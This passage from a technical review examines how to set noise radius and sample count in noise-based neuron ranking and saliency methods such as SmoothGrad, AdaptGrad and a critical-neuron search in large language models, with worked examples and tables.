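They used the same passage and settings for 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The number of critical neurons ranged from three in several models to 45 in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, masking seven neurons raised the perplexity on Wikipedia articles to 3.9 million, from 5.4. Guessing at random among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 128,000, so the damaged model was confidently predicting the wrong tokens. Most critical neurons were in the down-projections of the first or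 last few layers. The down-projection is the last step of a layer's MLP (a small network inside each layer), and it converts a long list of intermediate values back to the width of the model's hidden state.

Masking a single neuron from a critical set did little harm. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, masking any three of the four critical neurons raised the perplexity from 17.9 to at most 24.9, while masking all four raised it to 1.6 million. The number of critical neurons the search finds is therefore the rank of the lowest-ranked neuron needed to make the model collapse. If the ranking puts three of the four neurons at the top and the last one in 200th place, the search will find 200 critical neurons.

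The search can also include neurons that don't matter, because it only tests sets taken from the top of the ranking. Qin and colleagues checked every subset for two small models and found no unnecessary neurons, but they don't report this check for the seven neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a fine-tuned version of that model, has only three critical neurons. Either fine-tuning changed which neurons the model depends on, or some of the seven are unnecessary.

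### Comparison with other rankings

Qin and colleagues compared their ranking with three alternatives on three models of about 70 billion parameters. The alternatives ranked neurons by activation magnitude on clean text, by gradient magnitude (the size of the slope of the perplexity with respect to each neuron's activation), and at random. Masking neurons according to these alternatives never caused a collapse, even with 1,000 neurons masked. Masking by activation magnitude did moderate damage, while masking by gradient magnitude did little damage, which soon levelled off as more neurons were masked.

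They argue that the alternatives fail because they are static and miss how neurons respond to changes in the input. The gradient ranking has a simpler problem. It measures how perplexity responds to a tiny change in a neuron, while masking is a large change. In another experiment, they multiplied the activations of the seven Llama neurons by various factors:

| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 |
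| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 (masked) | 3,850,230 |
| −1 (sign reversed) | 25.81 |

Halving the activations had little effect, so the slope at the normal activations doesn't predict the collapse, which is another case of the saturation problem. The comparison also omits the most obvious alternative to input noise, the gradient of each neuron with respect to the input, so it doesn't show that noise ranks neurons better than the gradient would.

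The activation ranking may have come closer to finding the critical neurons than the perplexities suggest. If it had put six of the seven critical neurons in its top ten but left the seventh out of its top 1,000, the model would probably still have worked. Listing each critical neuron's rank under both methods would show whether this happened.

Among attention neurons, the noise score predicted damage in one model but not the other. Masking the 1,000 highest-scoring attention neurons in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct raised the perplexity to 109, compared with an average of 28 for random attention neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, masking the highest-scoring neurons did slightly less damage than masking random ones (a perplexity of 24 compared with 28). A similar comparison for the gate projection, another MLP component, is unusable because the paper's figures for random masking are identical to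 those it gives elsewhere for ranked masking.

### What the plateau test shows

Qin and colleagues justify α = 5 and K = 100 by raising each setting on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct until the number of critical neurons stopped changing. With K fixed at 100, the number fluctuated at low values of α, then stayed at 7 from α = 5 to α = 8, the highest value they plot. With α fixed at 5, the number settled at 7 once K exceeded 80, in a plot that runs to about 125.

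A plateau in K is reassuring because K affects only the sampling error, but this plateau is short. For a nearly linear neuron, going from 80 to 125 copies lowers the relative standard error only from 8.5% to 6.8%. Repeating the ranking at K = 100 with several random seeds would be a stronger test, since the published settings use a single seed.

A plateau in α is much weaker evidence, because changing α changes the target quantity. The result can settle at a value that doesn't answer the researcher's question. Take the peak neuron from the earlier comparison, exp(−50(x − 1)²), and a second neuron whose peak is twice as high but ten times as wide, 2exp(−(x − 1)²/2). Both are at the top of their peaks, x = 1. Their exact mean absolute responses are 1 − 1/√(1 + 100σ²) and 2 − 2/√(1 + σ²):

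| Radius | Narrow peak | Wide, high peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.61 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 1.75 |

The wide peak ranks first at every radius above about 1.6, but at a radius of 0.1 the narrow peak responds about 30 times as strongly as the wide one. A researcher who swept the radius from 5 to 8 would therefore see a stable ranking, but it would be wrong about which neuron reacts more to faint noise. At large radii, the response mostly reflects how high the activation is at x.

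The test also measures only how many neurons the search returns, so two different sets of seven, or the same seven in a different order, would look the same in the plot. It covers only one model, while the study uses the same α and K for 20 others, whose embeddings may have a different scale.

Qin and colleagues say the threshold at α = 5 exists because the noise must be strong enough to distinguish critical neurons from the rest. But if the neurons responded linearly, the same random draws would give the same ranking at any α. The fluctuations below 5 therefore suggest that the responses were not linear over this range, although rounding may also have affected the results at the smallest values of α, because the experiments used 16-bit numbers. If nonlinearity is the reason, the ranking at α = 5 may differ from the one that faint noise would give.

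### How large is α = 5?

The available evidence is indirect, but all of it suggests that noise with a standard deviation of 5 is very large relative to the embeddings.

The initial embeddings suggest that the noise is much larger than the trained ones. The default configuration for Llama models in Hugging Face's Transformers library initializes the embedding entries with a standard deviation of 0.02. Training changes the entries, but their standard deviation would have to grow 250-fold to match the noise.

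Another point of comparison is the distance between tokens. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured how far each token's embedding is from its nearest neighbour's in BERT-tiny, a very small language model. The median difference was 0.106 in the coordinate where the two embeddings differ most. Noise at α = 5 moves a typical coordinate by about 4, nearly 40 times as far. BERT-tiny is a different kind of model from Llama, so the comparison is only rough.

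*Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports vector lengths for two larger models, measured at the final layer. Those vectors appear to come after a normalization step that rescales them, so we can infer little from them about the embeddings at the input. The noise would be more than twice as long as the final-layer vectors in Llama-3.1-8B (5√4,096 = 320 per token, against around 140) and about as long in Qwen2.5-7B (about 300, against 300 to 330).

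Researchers use much less noise when they need the model to keep working. At α = 5, the training noise of Jain and colleagues has a standard deviation of about 0.008 per coordinate for a 30-token text. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) add small Gaussian noise to embeddings in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models to find uncertain steps in a model's reasoning. Continuations generated from the noisy embeddings stayed coherent and on topic. In one example, the noise lowered the probability of a mistaken word, "left", from 0.773 to 0.696, but that of a harmless word, "At", only from 0.252 to 0.248.

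This coherence check directly tests whether noise is local. Qin and colleagues could run a similar check by reporting the perplexity on their noisy copies. Anyone with the model's weights can also calculate the standard deviation of the embedding entries and compare it with α.

If the embedding entries in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had a standard deviation of 0.02, the cosine between a noisy embedding and the original would average 0.02/5 = 0.004. That is smaller than the typical cosine between two unrelated random directions in the model's 8,192 dimensions, which is about 0.011 in absolute value, so a noisy embedding would contain practically no trace of its token.

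### Local sensitivity or distance from noise?

If the noise does swamp the text, the noisy runs show how the model responds to random input. The score is then approximately

E|a(x) − a(noise)|

which is the distance between the neuron's activation on the text and its activations on noise. This is an inference from the size of the noise. Qin and colleagues do not interpret their score this way, and they don't report the noisy activations that would confirm or refute it.

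Such a score can rank neurons very differently than their local sensitivity would. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 50 on the text, and its activations on noise average about 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Neuron B has an activation of 1 on the text, and its activations on noise average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A's score is 50 and B's is about 1.8, so A would rank far above B even if faint noise changed B's activation a hundred times as much as A's.

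The same interpretation predicts that the scores level off as α grows. In Llama models, the attention and MLP parts of each layer first divide their input vector by its overall size, a step called RMSNorm, so they respond mainly to its direction. When α is large, x + αu points in nearly the same direction as the noise u, and increasing α further hardly changes that direction. The MLP activations then settle at the values they would have on pure noise, so the scores settle too.

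It would also help explain why the choice of text hardly matters. Qin and colleagues tried 16 texts in five languages on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and found the same three neurons each time. Overwhelming noise would make the noisy runs nearly the same for every text of a given length. (The count did vary, from 10 to 39, for texts of fewer than 10 tokens in the Llama model. Some of this may come from the second stage, which measures perplexity on the same few tokens.)

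The clean activations of the top-ranked neurons would also have to be similar for different texts, and research on massive activations offers a possible reason. These are exceptionally large values that appear in a few fixed positions of a language model's hidden state:

- Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, find that massive activations first emerge in one particular layer and then pass through later layers largely unchanged.
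- Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace them to a single number in the input to one layer's MLP. When it is extreme enough, a few columns of the down-projection's weights determine the output, so the same output positions become very large.
- *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) finds unusually long hidden vectors in Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen2 models, especially at the first token. They point in very similar directions within each model, and the pattern looks similar after fine-tuning.

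This resembles the findings of Qin and colleagues in several ways. Their critical neurons are mostly in the down-projection, don't depend on the text, and still cause a collapse when masked in related versions of the same model. In the multiplication experiment, which also fits, reversing the sign of the seven activations did far less harm than setting them to zero. This suggests that their size mattered more than their sign.

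Removing massive activations can change how a model works. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed the first layer's MLP output at the start token in Llama-3 8B, which eliminated both the massive activations and the attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention whatever the text is about. Qin and colleagues suggest investigating a link between attention sinks and the neurons they identify as critical. In their conference slides, they also connect the concentration in the down-projection to "super weights", single weights in that component whose removal badly damages a model.

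Qin and colleagues argue that their neurons aren't merely "scale outliers". Their main evidence is a test in which they masked the same neurons in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The perplexities were almost identical, which rules out rounding or overflow as the cause of the collapse. But a neuron with an activation of 50 has that activation at any precision, so the test doesn't show whether the neurons have unusually large activations. It also doesn't test the ranking, because it reuses one fixed set of neurons for each model.

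The weaker result of the activation-magnitude ranking is better evidence. It shows that ranking by clean activation, as computed in the paper, doesn't find the same set in the top 1,000. This is evidence against the idea that every critical neuron has a massive activation, since such neurons should rank near the top. However, the ranking may have missed some of them because it used signed values, which would put large negative activations at the bottom. The paper says only that it ranks neurons "by their activation values".

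The result doesn't rule out the broader idea that the score measures distance from noise. A neuron with an activation of 50 on both text and noise would rank high by magnitude but have a noise score near zero. A neuron with an activation of 0 on text and 20 on noise would rank low by magnitude but have a noise score far from zero.

Qin and colleagues could use their existing runs to report each top-ranked neuron's clean activation, its average noisy activation and the scatter around that average. If the clean and average noisy activations differ by much more than the scatter, the score mostly measures that difference. Repeating the ranking with noise much smaller than the embeddings would then show whether the same neurons are also the most locally sensitive.

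None of this undermines the finding that masking these neurons causes a collapse, because the second stage tests that directly. A ranking can be useful for finding candidate neurons whatever it measures, but these scores shouldn't be used as evidence of how neurons respond to small changes in a text.

### How many noisy copies does a ranking need?

A ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so errors matter only if they are large enough, relative to the gaps between scores, to change that order. Even a small error can swap two neurons that are nearly tied.

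Take two nearly linear neurons with exact mean absolute responses of 1.1 and 1.0. With K = 100, each estimate has a relative standard error of 7.6%. If each neuron gets its own noise, the standard error of the difference between them is

0.076 × √(1.1² + 1.0²) = 0.112

The true difference of 0.1 is only 0.89 standard errors, so the estimates come out in the wrong order 19% of the time. To get the order right 95% of the time, the difference must be 1.645 standard errors, which takes about 340 copies.

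In practice, the two neurons share the noise in each run. How much this helps depends on how similarly the noise moves them:

| Noise | Correlation between the two changes | Wrong order at K = 100 | Copies for 95% correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0 | 19% | 340 |
| Shared | 0 | 19% | 340 |
| Shared | 0.5 | 16% | 265 |
| Shared | 0.9 | 3% | 77 |

With separate noise, ranking two neurons whose responses differ by a factor of two would take only about 8 copies for the same confidence, compared with the 57 needed to measure one response with a standard error of 10%. If the responses differed by 1%, it would take about 31,000 copies.

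Near ties matter more when there are many of them. Suppose a critical neuron has an exact score of 1.1, and 1,000 unimportant neurons each have a score of 1.0. With K = 100 and uncorrelated changes, each unimportant neuron has a 19% chance of ranking above the critical one, so the search would return about 190 extra neurons on average. If each unimportant neuron's changes had a correlation of 0.9 with the critical neuron's, the average would fall to about 30.

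These figures assume nearly linear neurons, so they may not apply at α = 5. Neuron A, with a score of 50 and a scatter of 1, would have a relative standard error of 0.2% at K = 100, and a few copies would be enough to rank it correctly. If all seven Llama neurons were like this, the count should have settled long before K reached 80. So at least one probably has a widely scattered response or a score close to another neuron's. Publishing the scores around seventh place, with their standard errors, would show how reliable the ranking is.

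### Adding noise inside the network

Some researchers add noise to a network's hidden activations instead of its input. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) runs an image classifier T times on the same image, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ after each layer's activation function, and records how often the classifier predicts each class.

They prove that each layer's noisy activations split into two parts. The first is proportional to σ and doesn't depend on the input. The second depends on the input, but its size has a limit that doesn't grow with σ. With enough noise, the first part dominates, and the distribution of predictions depends only on the model. This supports the concern about α = 5, although the theorem is about noise added in every layer, and Qin and colleagues add it only to the input.

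Ren and colleagues use large values of σ to study the model itself and small values to study individual images. Large noise can, for example, help detect a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model predict an attacker's chosen class whenever a trigger pattern appears. The predictions of backdoored models concentrated on that class under such noise. In the small range, a classifier still usually recognised a typical photograph of a horse at σ = 0.2, but its predictions for an unusual one began to shift to classes such as "bird" or "airplane" at a lower σ.

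For individual images, Ren and colleagues measure the "escape noise", the smallest σ at which the network predicts the original class in no more than half of the runs, instead of fixing σ in advance. Networks trained with more randomly assigned labels had lower average escape noise, a pattern that did not appear consistently when noise was added to the inputs or weights. In another test, escape noise correlated strongly with established measures of how typical an image is, but input noise showed similar trends, so hidden noise isn't always necessary.

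Sampling error tends to make the estimate of escape noise too low. If the original class has a 55% chance of winning each run at some σ, there is still about an 18% chance that it wins 50 or fewer of 100 runs. A researcher who raises σ in small steps and stops at the first such result has several chances to stop too early. Finer steps can make this worse unless the sample count T also increases.

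Daniel (2024) chose the radius differently in experiments on GPT-2 small, an early language model. He perturbed the hidden state entering layer 6 by lengths of up to 101 and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over about 2 million tokens. For comparison, he gives the average distance between two real hidden states, which is 81.59. A perturbation of length 20 is about a quarter of that distance, and one of length 101 exceeds it.

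The effect of a perturbation depended on its direction as well as its length. Random directions changed the output least. Directions with the same correlations between coordinates as real hidden states changed it significantly more, and differences between two real states changed it slightly more than that. Most of the random noise went into directions to which the model hardly responded, which is the opposite of the earlier concern that unnatural noise might trigger behaviour that real data never does.

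Using completely random directions as a baseline misled earlier researchers. They were puzzled that the errors of sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into interpretable parts, changed GPT-2's output much more than random perturbations of the same length. When Daniel used the more realistic directions as the baseline, most of the difference disappeared at layer 6, though results varied between layers.

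His experiments measure how the output responds to a hidden state, so they don't rank neurons by their response to the input. But the noise that Qin and colleagues add to embeddings also has a completely random direction. Differences between the embeddings of real tokens would be a useful alternative, because they have natural lengths and realistic directions. A neuron that ranked high with both kinds of perturbation would be more likely to respond strongly to changes in the text.

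## Rules, defaults and tests for setting the two numbers

Qin and colleagues chose their two settings with a plateau test, raising each until the result stopped changing. SmoothGrad users often start from the values in the original paper, a radius of 10% to 20% of the input range and 50 samples. Later papers have proposed rules based on the range of the data or on a numerical score. With any of these rules, the researcher still has to decide what to measure. After that, a short pilot run can usually settle the sample count.

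### Where "10% to 20%" and "50 samples" come from

Smilkov and colleagues chose both numbers by judging sensitivity maps by eye. They drew maps for five photographs of gazelles at a series of noise levels, using the Inception v3 image classifier and 50 samples per map. Noise of 10% to 20% of the input range seemed to best balance sharpness against keeping the photograph's structure. They then fixed the noise at 10%, varied the number of samples, and saw little change beyond 50. They also tried different noise levels on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and noted that the ideal noise level depends on the input.

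The advice on sample count is weaker than it sounds, because averaging reduces sampling error by the same proportion for every network. The error of an average of 50 gradients is 14% of the error of a single gradient. At 100 samples it is 10%, and at 200 it is 7%. A viewer will therefore see large changes at first and small ones later, even if the error that remains at 50 samples is large compared with the true slopes.

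The way Smilkov and colleagues displayed their maps could also hide changes from adding samples. They recommend capping values at about the 99th percentile, since a few very large slopes would otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. Capping makes the top 1% of pixels look equally bright, so a viewer can't see whether more samples would change their order. Comparing the maps numerically can reveal such changes, and the *SAM* experiment found that the maps of ordinary classifiers still differed measurably between 50 samples and higher counts.

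In their paper on the axioms of smoothing, Zhou and colleagues also suggest about 50 samples. Their evidence is of the same kind, since they cite the earlier practice and show maps of a dog photograph that look convincing at that number.

### Defaults in software

Many people never choose the two numbers because their software has defaults. The help page for the R package innsight, *SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad×Input*, lists defaults of 50 samples and a noise level of 0.1, which the package multiplies by the range of the data. The SmoothGrad page for the Python library Xplique lists 50 samples and a noise setting of 0.2, but this 0.2 is the standard deviation itself, in the input's units. Captum's Noise Tunnel also takes the standard deviation directly, with defaults of 5 samples and a standard deviation of 1.0.

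The table shows what these defaults mean for a photograph that uses the full colour range. The last column is for colour values after standard ImageNet preprocessing, which range from about −2.12 to 2.64.

| Software | Samples | Radius setting | σ on a 0 to 1 scale | σ after preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| innsight | 50 | 0.1 × range of the data | 0.10 (10% of the range) | 0.48 (10%) |
| Xplique | 50 | 0.2 in input units | 0.20 (20%) | 0.20 (4%) |
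| Captum | 5 | 1.0 in input units | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (21%) |

On the 0 to 1 scale, the radii differ by a factor of ten. At Captum's default, a medium grey value of 0.5 would leave the valid range in 62% of the noisy copies. After preprocessing, the same default is close to what Smilkov and colleagues advise, while Xplique's is a fifth of what it was relative to the input range. Xplique's page warns users about this and recommends about 20% of the input range, or 0.4 for inputs between −1 and 1, though its code example uses 0.15.

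Scaling by the range avoids this problem for photographs but can cause another for tables whose columns have different scales. One of innsight's examples uses the iris dataset, which lists the lengths and widths of flower parts. Values in the whole table run from 0.1 to 7.9 centimetres, so a noise level of 0.1 gives σ = 0.78. That is slightly more than the standard deviation of petal width across all the flowers (0.76), but less than half that of petal length (1.77). Standardizing each column first, or setting σ separately for each, would avoid the mismatch.

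The sample counts also matter, because the standard error with 5 samples is 3.2 times as large as with 50. Two people who run "SmoothGrad with default settings" on the same network and photograph may therefore get quite different maps, even if neither made a mistake.

### Keeping the noise within the pixel range

The radius can be made less arbitrary by basing it on how much noise an input can take before its values become impossible. In the axiomatic paper, Zhou and colleagues propose choosing σ so that the noise added to a coordinate stays between −r and r with 90% or 95% probability, where r is the dataset's maximum value minus its mean. For ImageNet colours on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean is about 0.45, so r is about 0.55. Normal noise stays within 1.96 standard deviations 95% of the time, so σ = 0.55/1.96 ≈ 0.28. At 90%, σ is about 0.33.

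Both values are well above the 10% to 20% that Smilkov and colleagues preferred. They also push some colours out of the valid range, because r measures the distance from an average pixel to the maximum, and many pixels are brighter than average. With σ = 0.28, a pixel at 0.9 leaves the range in 36% of the copies.

In a second paper, *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (2024), Zhou, Wang and colleagues apply the idea to each pixel separately. They first measured how often SmoothGrad produces pixel values outside the valid input range. They made 50 noisy copies of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with σ at 20% of the input range. On average, 12.62% of the pixel values fell outside the range, and every photograph had some that did.

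Unsurprisingly, every photograph was affected. Even a noisy copy of a uniformly medium-grey photograph would have about 1.2% of its 150,528 values out of range. The 12.62% is more informative. It is plausible, since pixels spread evenly over the range would give 16%, but it may be slightly too low. In an illustration, the paper uses −2.12 (the minimum for red after preprocessing) and 2.64 (the maximum for blue) as the limits for all colours. Red can't exceed 2.25 in a real photograph, so these limits count some impossible reds as valid.

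To reduce the number of impossible values, they introduce AdaptGrad, which gives each pixel value its own radius:

σᵢ = mᵢ/(√2 · erfinv((1 + c)/2))

Here mᵢ is the distance from value i to the nearer end of the range, c is a confidence level, and erfinv is the inverse of the error function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. At the recommended c = 0.95, the formula as printed becomes σᵢ = mᵢ/2.24, which keeps the noise within a distance of mᵢ 97.5% of the time. This is stricter than the intended 95%, which only requires σᵢ = mᵢ/1.96. The formula would give that value if it used c in place of (1 + c)/2.

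| Pixel value | Out of range, SmoothGrad (σ = 0.2) | AdaptGrad's σ | Out of range, AdaptGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 0.045 | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 11% | 0.11 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 (medium grey) | 1.2% | 0.22 | 2.5% |

AdaptGrad therefore adds no noise to black or white pixels, and slightly more than SmoothGrad to medium grey ones. This changes the quantity being estimated to an average over noise whose size depends on each pixel's brightness, rather than over equal noise in every coordinate. If a neuron responds to the interior of a dark object becoming brighter, AdaptGrad's samples will hardly cover that change.

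The reported results favour AdaptGrad, but they are hard to interpret. Its maps looked cleaner, even with only 10 samples. On sparseness, a measure of how much a map concentrates on a few pixels, it scored higher than SmoothGrad on all three networks:

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | AdaptGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.542 | 0.533 | 0.561 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.555 | 0.542 | 0.562 |
| ResNet50 | 0.563 | 0.554 | 0.566 |

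The differences are small and have no error bars, and a sparse map can concentrate on the wrong pixels. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such scores evaluate an explanation only indirectly.

The comparison also changes both the range of the noisy inputs and the amount of noise. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, AdaptGrad's noise vector is only about 64% as long as SmoothGrad's at σ = 0.2. Less noise usually means less scatter between the gradients, which might explain why 10 samples were enough for a clean map. Comparing AdaptGrad with SmoothGrad at σ = 0.13, where the total amount of noise is the same, would test whether staying in range helps in itself.

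Their results on handwritten digits fit this concern. On a test of whether explanations stay the same when all inputs shift by a constant, the plain gradient scored 0.3483, AdaptGrad 0.3480 and SmoothGrad 0.3625. AdaptGrad scored almost the same as the plain gradient, probably because most of a digit image is pure black and so receives no noise.

AdaptGrad also replaces one arbitrary number with another, the confidence level c. Raising c from 0.95 to 0.999 reduces every σᵢ by about a third, and the choice of c is still "empirical" by the paper's own account.

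An input can also stay in the pixel range and still be unrealistic, as television static is. Take the earlier neuron x₁ + 5 max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 0.1), whose two inputs are always equal in real data, and suppose both are 0.5. AdaptGrad would give each a σ of 0.22, which keeps almost every individual value in range. But the two inputs would differ by enough to activate the second term in 38% of the noisy copies, and the smoothed gradient would be (2.88, −1.88) instead of (1, 0), the gradient on real data.

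Sarpong and Commey recommend the more thorough remedy of drawing the perturbed inputs from a generative model trained to produce realistic data, but the researcher then has to verify that model too. The range also doesn't help with a language model's embeddings, which have no fixed minimum or maximum.

### Choosing the radius by a score

Instead of judging maps by eye, a researcher could give each map a numerical score and pick the radius that scores best. The infidelity measure of Yeh and colleagues is a natural candidate. It tests whether an explanation correctly predicts how the output changes when the input does. With Φ as the explanation and I as a random change to the input,

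infidelity = E[(I·Φ − (a(x) − a(x − I)))²]

The first term, I·Φ, is the change that the explanation predicts, and the second is the actual change. If a map assigns slopes of 2 and 1 to two pixels and the perturbation I lowers both by 0.1, the predicted drop is 0.3. If the actual drop is 0.5, this perturbation contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to the average. Lower scores are better, and a linear neuron's gradient scores zero.

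On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad lowered the infidelity of the plain gradient from 4.12 to 1.84 and also reduced its max-sensitivity. The benefits were less consistent on other data. For CIFAR-10 photographs, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94 while max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15, and for ImageNet, infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24.

They also varied the smoothing radius on the digits from 0.1 to 2.0. Infidelity first fell and then gradually rose, whereas sensitivity kept falling. Infidelity is therefore more useful for choosing a radius, because minimizing sensitivity would always lead to the largest radius available.

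A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which smoothing must help. The smoothed map's infidelity is at most C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) times the average infidelity of the unsmoothed maps around x. C₂ is small when the errors of neighbouring maps cancel. C₁ is small when the network's response to the change I varies little between neighbouring inputs, relative to the maps' errors. The theorem is stated for C₁ up to 0.71, but the proof only works below 0.25, because above that the denominator is negative and the bound makes no sense. Wider smoothing tends to raise C₁, because the network's responses differ more between inputs that are further apart, which fits the eventual rise in infidelity.

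It is less clear whether a lower infidelity score helps people. Yeh and colleagues trained one classifier to rely on a picture and another to rely on its caption, then asked 16 people to tell from an explanation which one a classifier was using. Smoothing the gradient lowered its infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38 but raised people's accuracy only from 47% to 50%. Each explanation received 32 answers, so the difference is one answer, and guessing would also give 50%. An explanation designed to minimize infidelity for this exact question reached 88%.

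Infidelity is hard to use for choosing σ mainly because computing it also requires perturbations, whose size the researcher has to choose. If these perturbations are Gaussian with radius σ_I, minimizing the infidelity means fitting a linear function to the outputs at noisy copies of x, as C-LIME does. The best Φ is then the smoothed gradient at radius σ_I, so the search for σ always returns the σ_I that the researcher chose.

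The earlier neuron with two waves, 0.1 sin(50x₁) + sin(2x₂), shows how completely the verdict can change. The table gives the exact infidelity of three maps at the point where both inputs are zero, multiplied by 1,000:

| Map | Slopes for x₁ and x₂ | Scored with σ_I = 0.02 | Scored with σ_I = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point gradient | 5.00, 2.00 | 2.2 | 255 |
| Smoothed, σ = 0.02 | 3.03, 2.00 | 0.6 | 97 |
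| Smoothed, σ = 0.1 | 0.00002, 1.96 | 4.3 | 5 |

The widest smoothing is the worst of the three when the scoring perturbations are small, even worse than no smoothing, but it is by far the best when they are larger. Sarpong and Commey list this dependence on the noise distribution as the main limitation of infidelity.

The score is more useful when the question involves perturbations that aren't Gaussian. For example, a researcher who wants to predict what happens when part of a photograph is covered can compute infidelity by removing random squares, as Yeh and colleagues did, and look for the Gaussian radius whose map predicts the effects best. But they could also directly calculate the map that minimizes infidelity for those perturbations. For the digits, where the perturbation replaced the image with a noisy blank one, the directly calculated map had an infidelity of 0.51, compared with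 SmoothGrad's 1.84. However, it took a lot of computation, as Yeh and colleagues used 20,000 sampled perturbations to calculate it.

Other scores may give conflicting results on whether to smooth at all. In the axiomatic paper's experiments, SmoothGrad did better than the plain gradient at locating objects (0.704 against 0.641) and on the test with shifted inputs (0.592 against 0.502). It did worse on sparseness and on a test of whether explanations reflect what the network has learned. If a researcher tries several scores and reports the one that favours their radius, the choice of radius still depends on their preference.

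### A procedure for choosing both numbers

The radius has to come from the question, then, while the sample count can come from data. The following procedure combines the results of the earlier sections:

1. Write down the target quantity as a formula.
2. Fix the radius from the question.
3. Run a pilot of about 20 noisy copies at that radius and calculate the mean and standard deviation s of the readings.
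4. Choose a tolerance ε, the largest standard error you can accept, and calculate n = (s/ε)².
5. Run n fresh copies, then repeat with a new random seed.
6. Repeat the measurement at half the radius and at double the radius.

How to fix the radius depends on the question. If it concerns a real disturbance, such as sensor noise or measurement error in a medical record, the researcher should measure the size of that disturbance. For the effect of a tiny change the answer is the point gradient, with no noise at all. To compare a result with a published one, they should match the published σ after converting the units. If the only goal is a readable picture, no radius is correct, and it is better to show maps at several radii than to defend one. (If the gradient has to come from activations that contain random errors, the best-radius formula for activation-only estimators applies.)

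Suppose an engineer wants to know how much a camera's sensor noise disturbs one neuron in an image classifier. The direction of the change doesn't matter, so the target is the mean absolute response, E|a(x + σu) − a(x)|. To set σ, the engineer photographs the same still scene many times. On a scale from 0 to 1, each colour value varies between shots with a standard deviation of 0.02, so σ = 0.02, or 2% of the range. This is far below SmoothGrad's 10% to 20%, which was chosen for a different purpose.

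The pilot of 20 copies gives a mean response of 0.068 with a standard deviation of 0.046. The engineer wants a standard error of no more than 5% of the response, or 0.0034, so

n = (0.046/0.0034)² = 183

If the pilot's 20 readings are normally distributed, its estimate of the variance, and therefore of n, has a standard error of about 32%. Multiplying n by 1.5 is a reasonable safety margin and brings the sample count to 275.

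The first run of 275 copies gives 0.0738 with a standard error of 0.0030. A second run with a new seed gives 0.0699. If both standard errors are about 0.0030, the two runs should typically differ by about 0.0030 × √2 = 0.0042. They differ by 0.0039, so they agree as well as expected. A much larger difference would suggest a few rare, large responses or a fault in the code, such as noise that isn't independent between copies. Combining the two runs gives 0.072 with a standard error of 0.002, or 3%.

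We can check this answer if the neuron is simple enough. Let it be a ReLU that takes the photograph directly, with weights of length 5 and a weighted sum of 0.1. Its exact mean absolute response is 0.0715. The exact values at the other two radii are as follows:

| σ | Mean absolute response | Response divided by σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0395 | 3.95 |
| 0.02 | 0.0715 | 3.57 |
| 0.04 | 0.1200 | 3.00 |

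The last column falls by about a quarter, rather than staying constant as it would for a linear neuron, because stronger noise switches the neuron off more often and its activation can't drop below zero. A camera with twice the noise would therefore disturb the neuron by less than twice as much. Measuring only at σ = 0.01 and scaling up the result would have given a prediction of 0.158 at σ = 0.04, which is 32% too high.

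The engineer reports these extra measurements to show how much the answer depends on the radius. Unlike a plateau test, they don't affect the choice of radius, which came from the camera. If the result changes a lot between the three radii, the original measurement of 0.02 needs to be accurate.

For a gradient map, the same calculation uses V, the total variance of the gradient at one noisy copy. The researcher needs n = V/(0.01‖g_σ‖²) for a typical error of 10% of the smoothed gradient's length. The pilot average tends to be longer than g_σ, so they should first subtract V/20 from its squared length. Suppose the pilot gives V = 40 and an average gradient with a squared length of 3. The corrected squared length is 3 − 40/20 = 1, and n is 4,000. Without the correction, n would be 1,333, a third of the required number. The usual 50 samples would leave a typical error of 89% of the gradient's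 length for this network.

If the goal is to rank neurons, s should be based on the difference between two neurons' responses to the same noise, and ε on the gap between neurons near the cut-off.

### When a pilot misleads

A pilot of 20 copies can miss rare variation. For example, the earlier inactive ReLU neuron, with a weighted sum of −1 and a weight vector of length 1, is activated by 2.3% of noisy copies at σ = 0.5. There is a 63% chance that none of the 20 copies activates it, in which case the formula gives n = 0.

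The calculation also fails in the remaining 37% of pilots. If one copy activates the neuron, the researcher estimates the activation probability as 5% and calculates that a relative standard error of 10% requires 2,000 samples. If two copies activate it, the calculation gives about 950. The correct number is about 4,300, so every possible pilot of 20 copies gives a sample count that is too low.

For neurons that rarely activate, a better rule is to count active copies instead of all copies. The relative standard error of the activation probability is then about one over the square root of the number of active copies, so about 100 active copies give a 10% error. The researcher can keep sampling until they have that many, with an upper limit on the total number of copies in case the neuron never activates.

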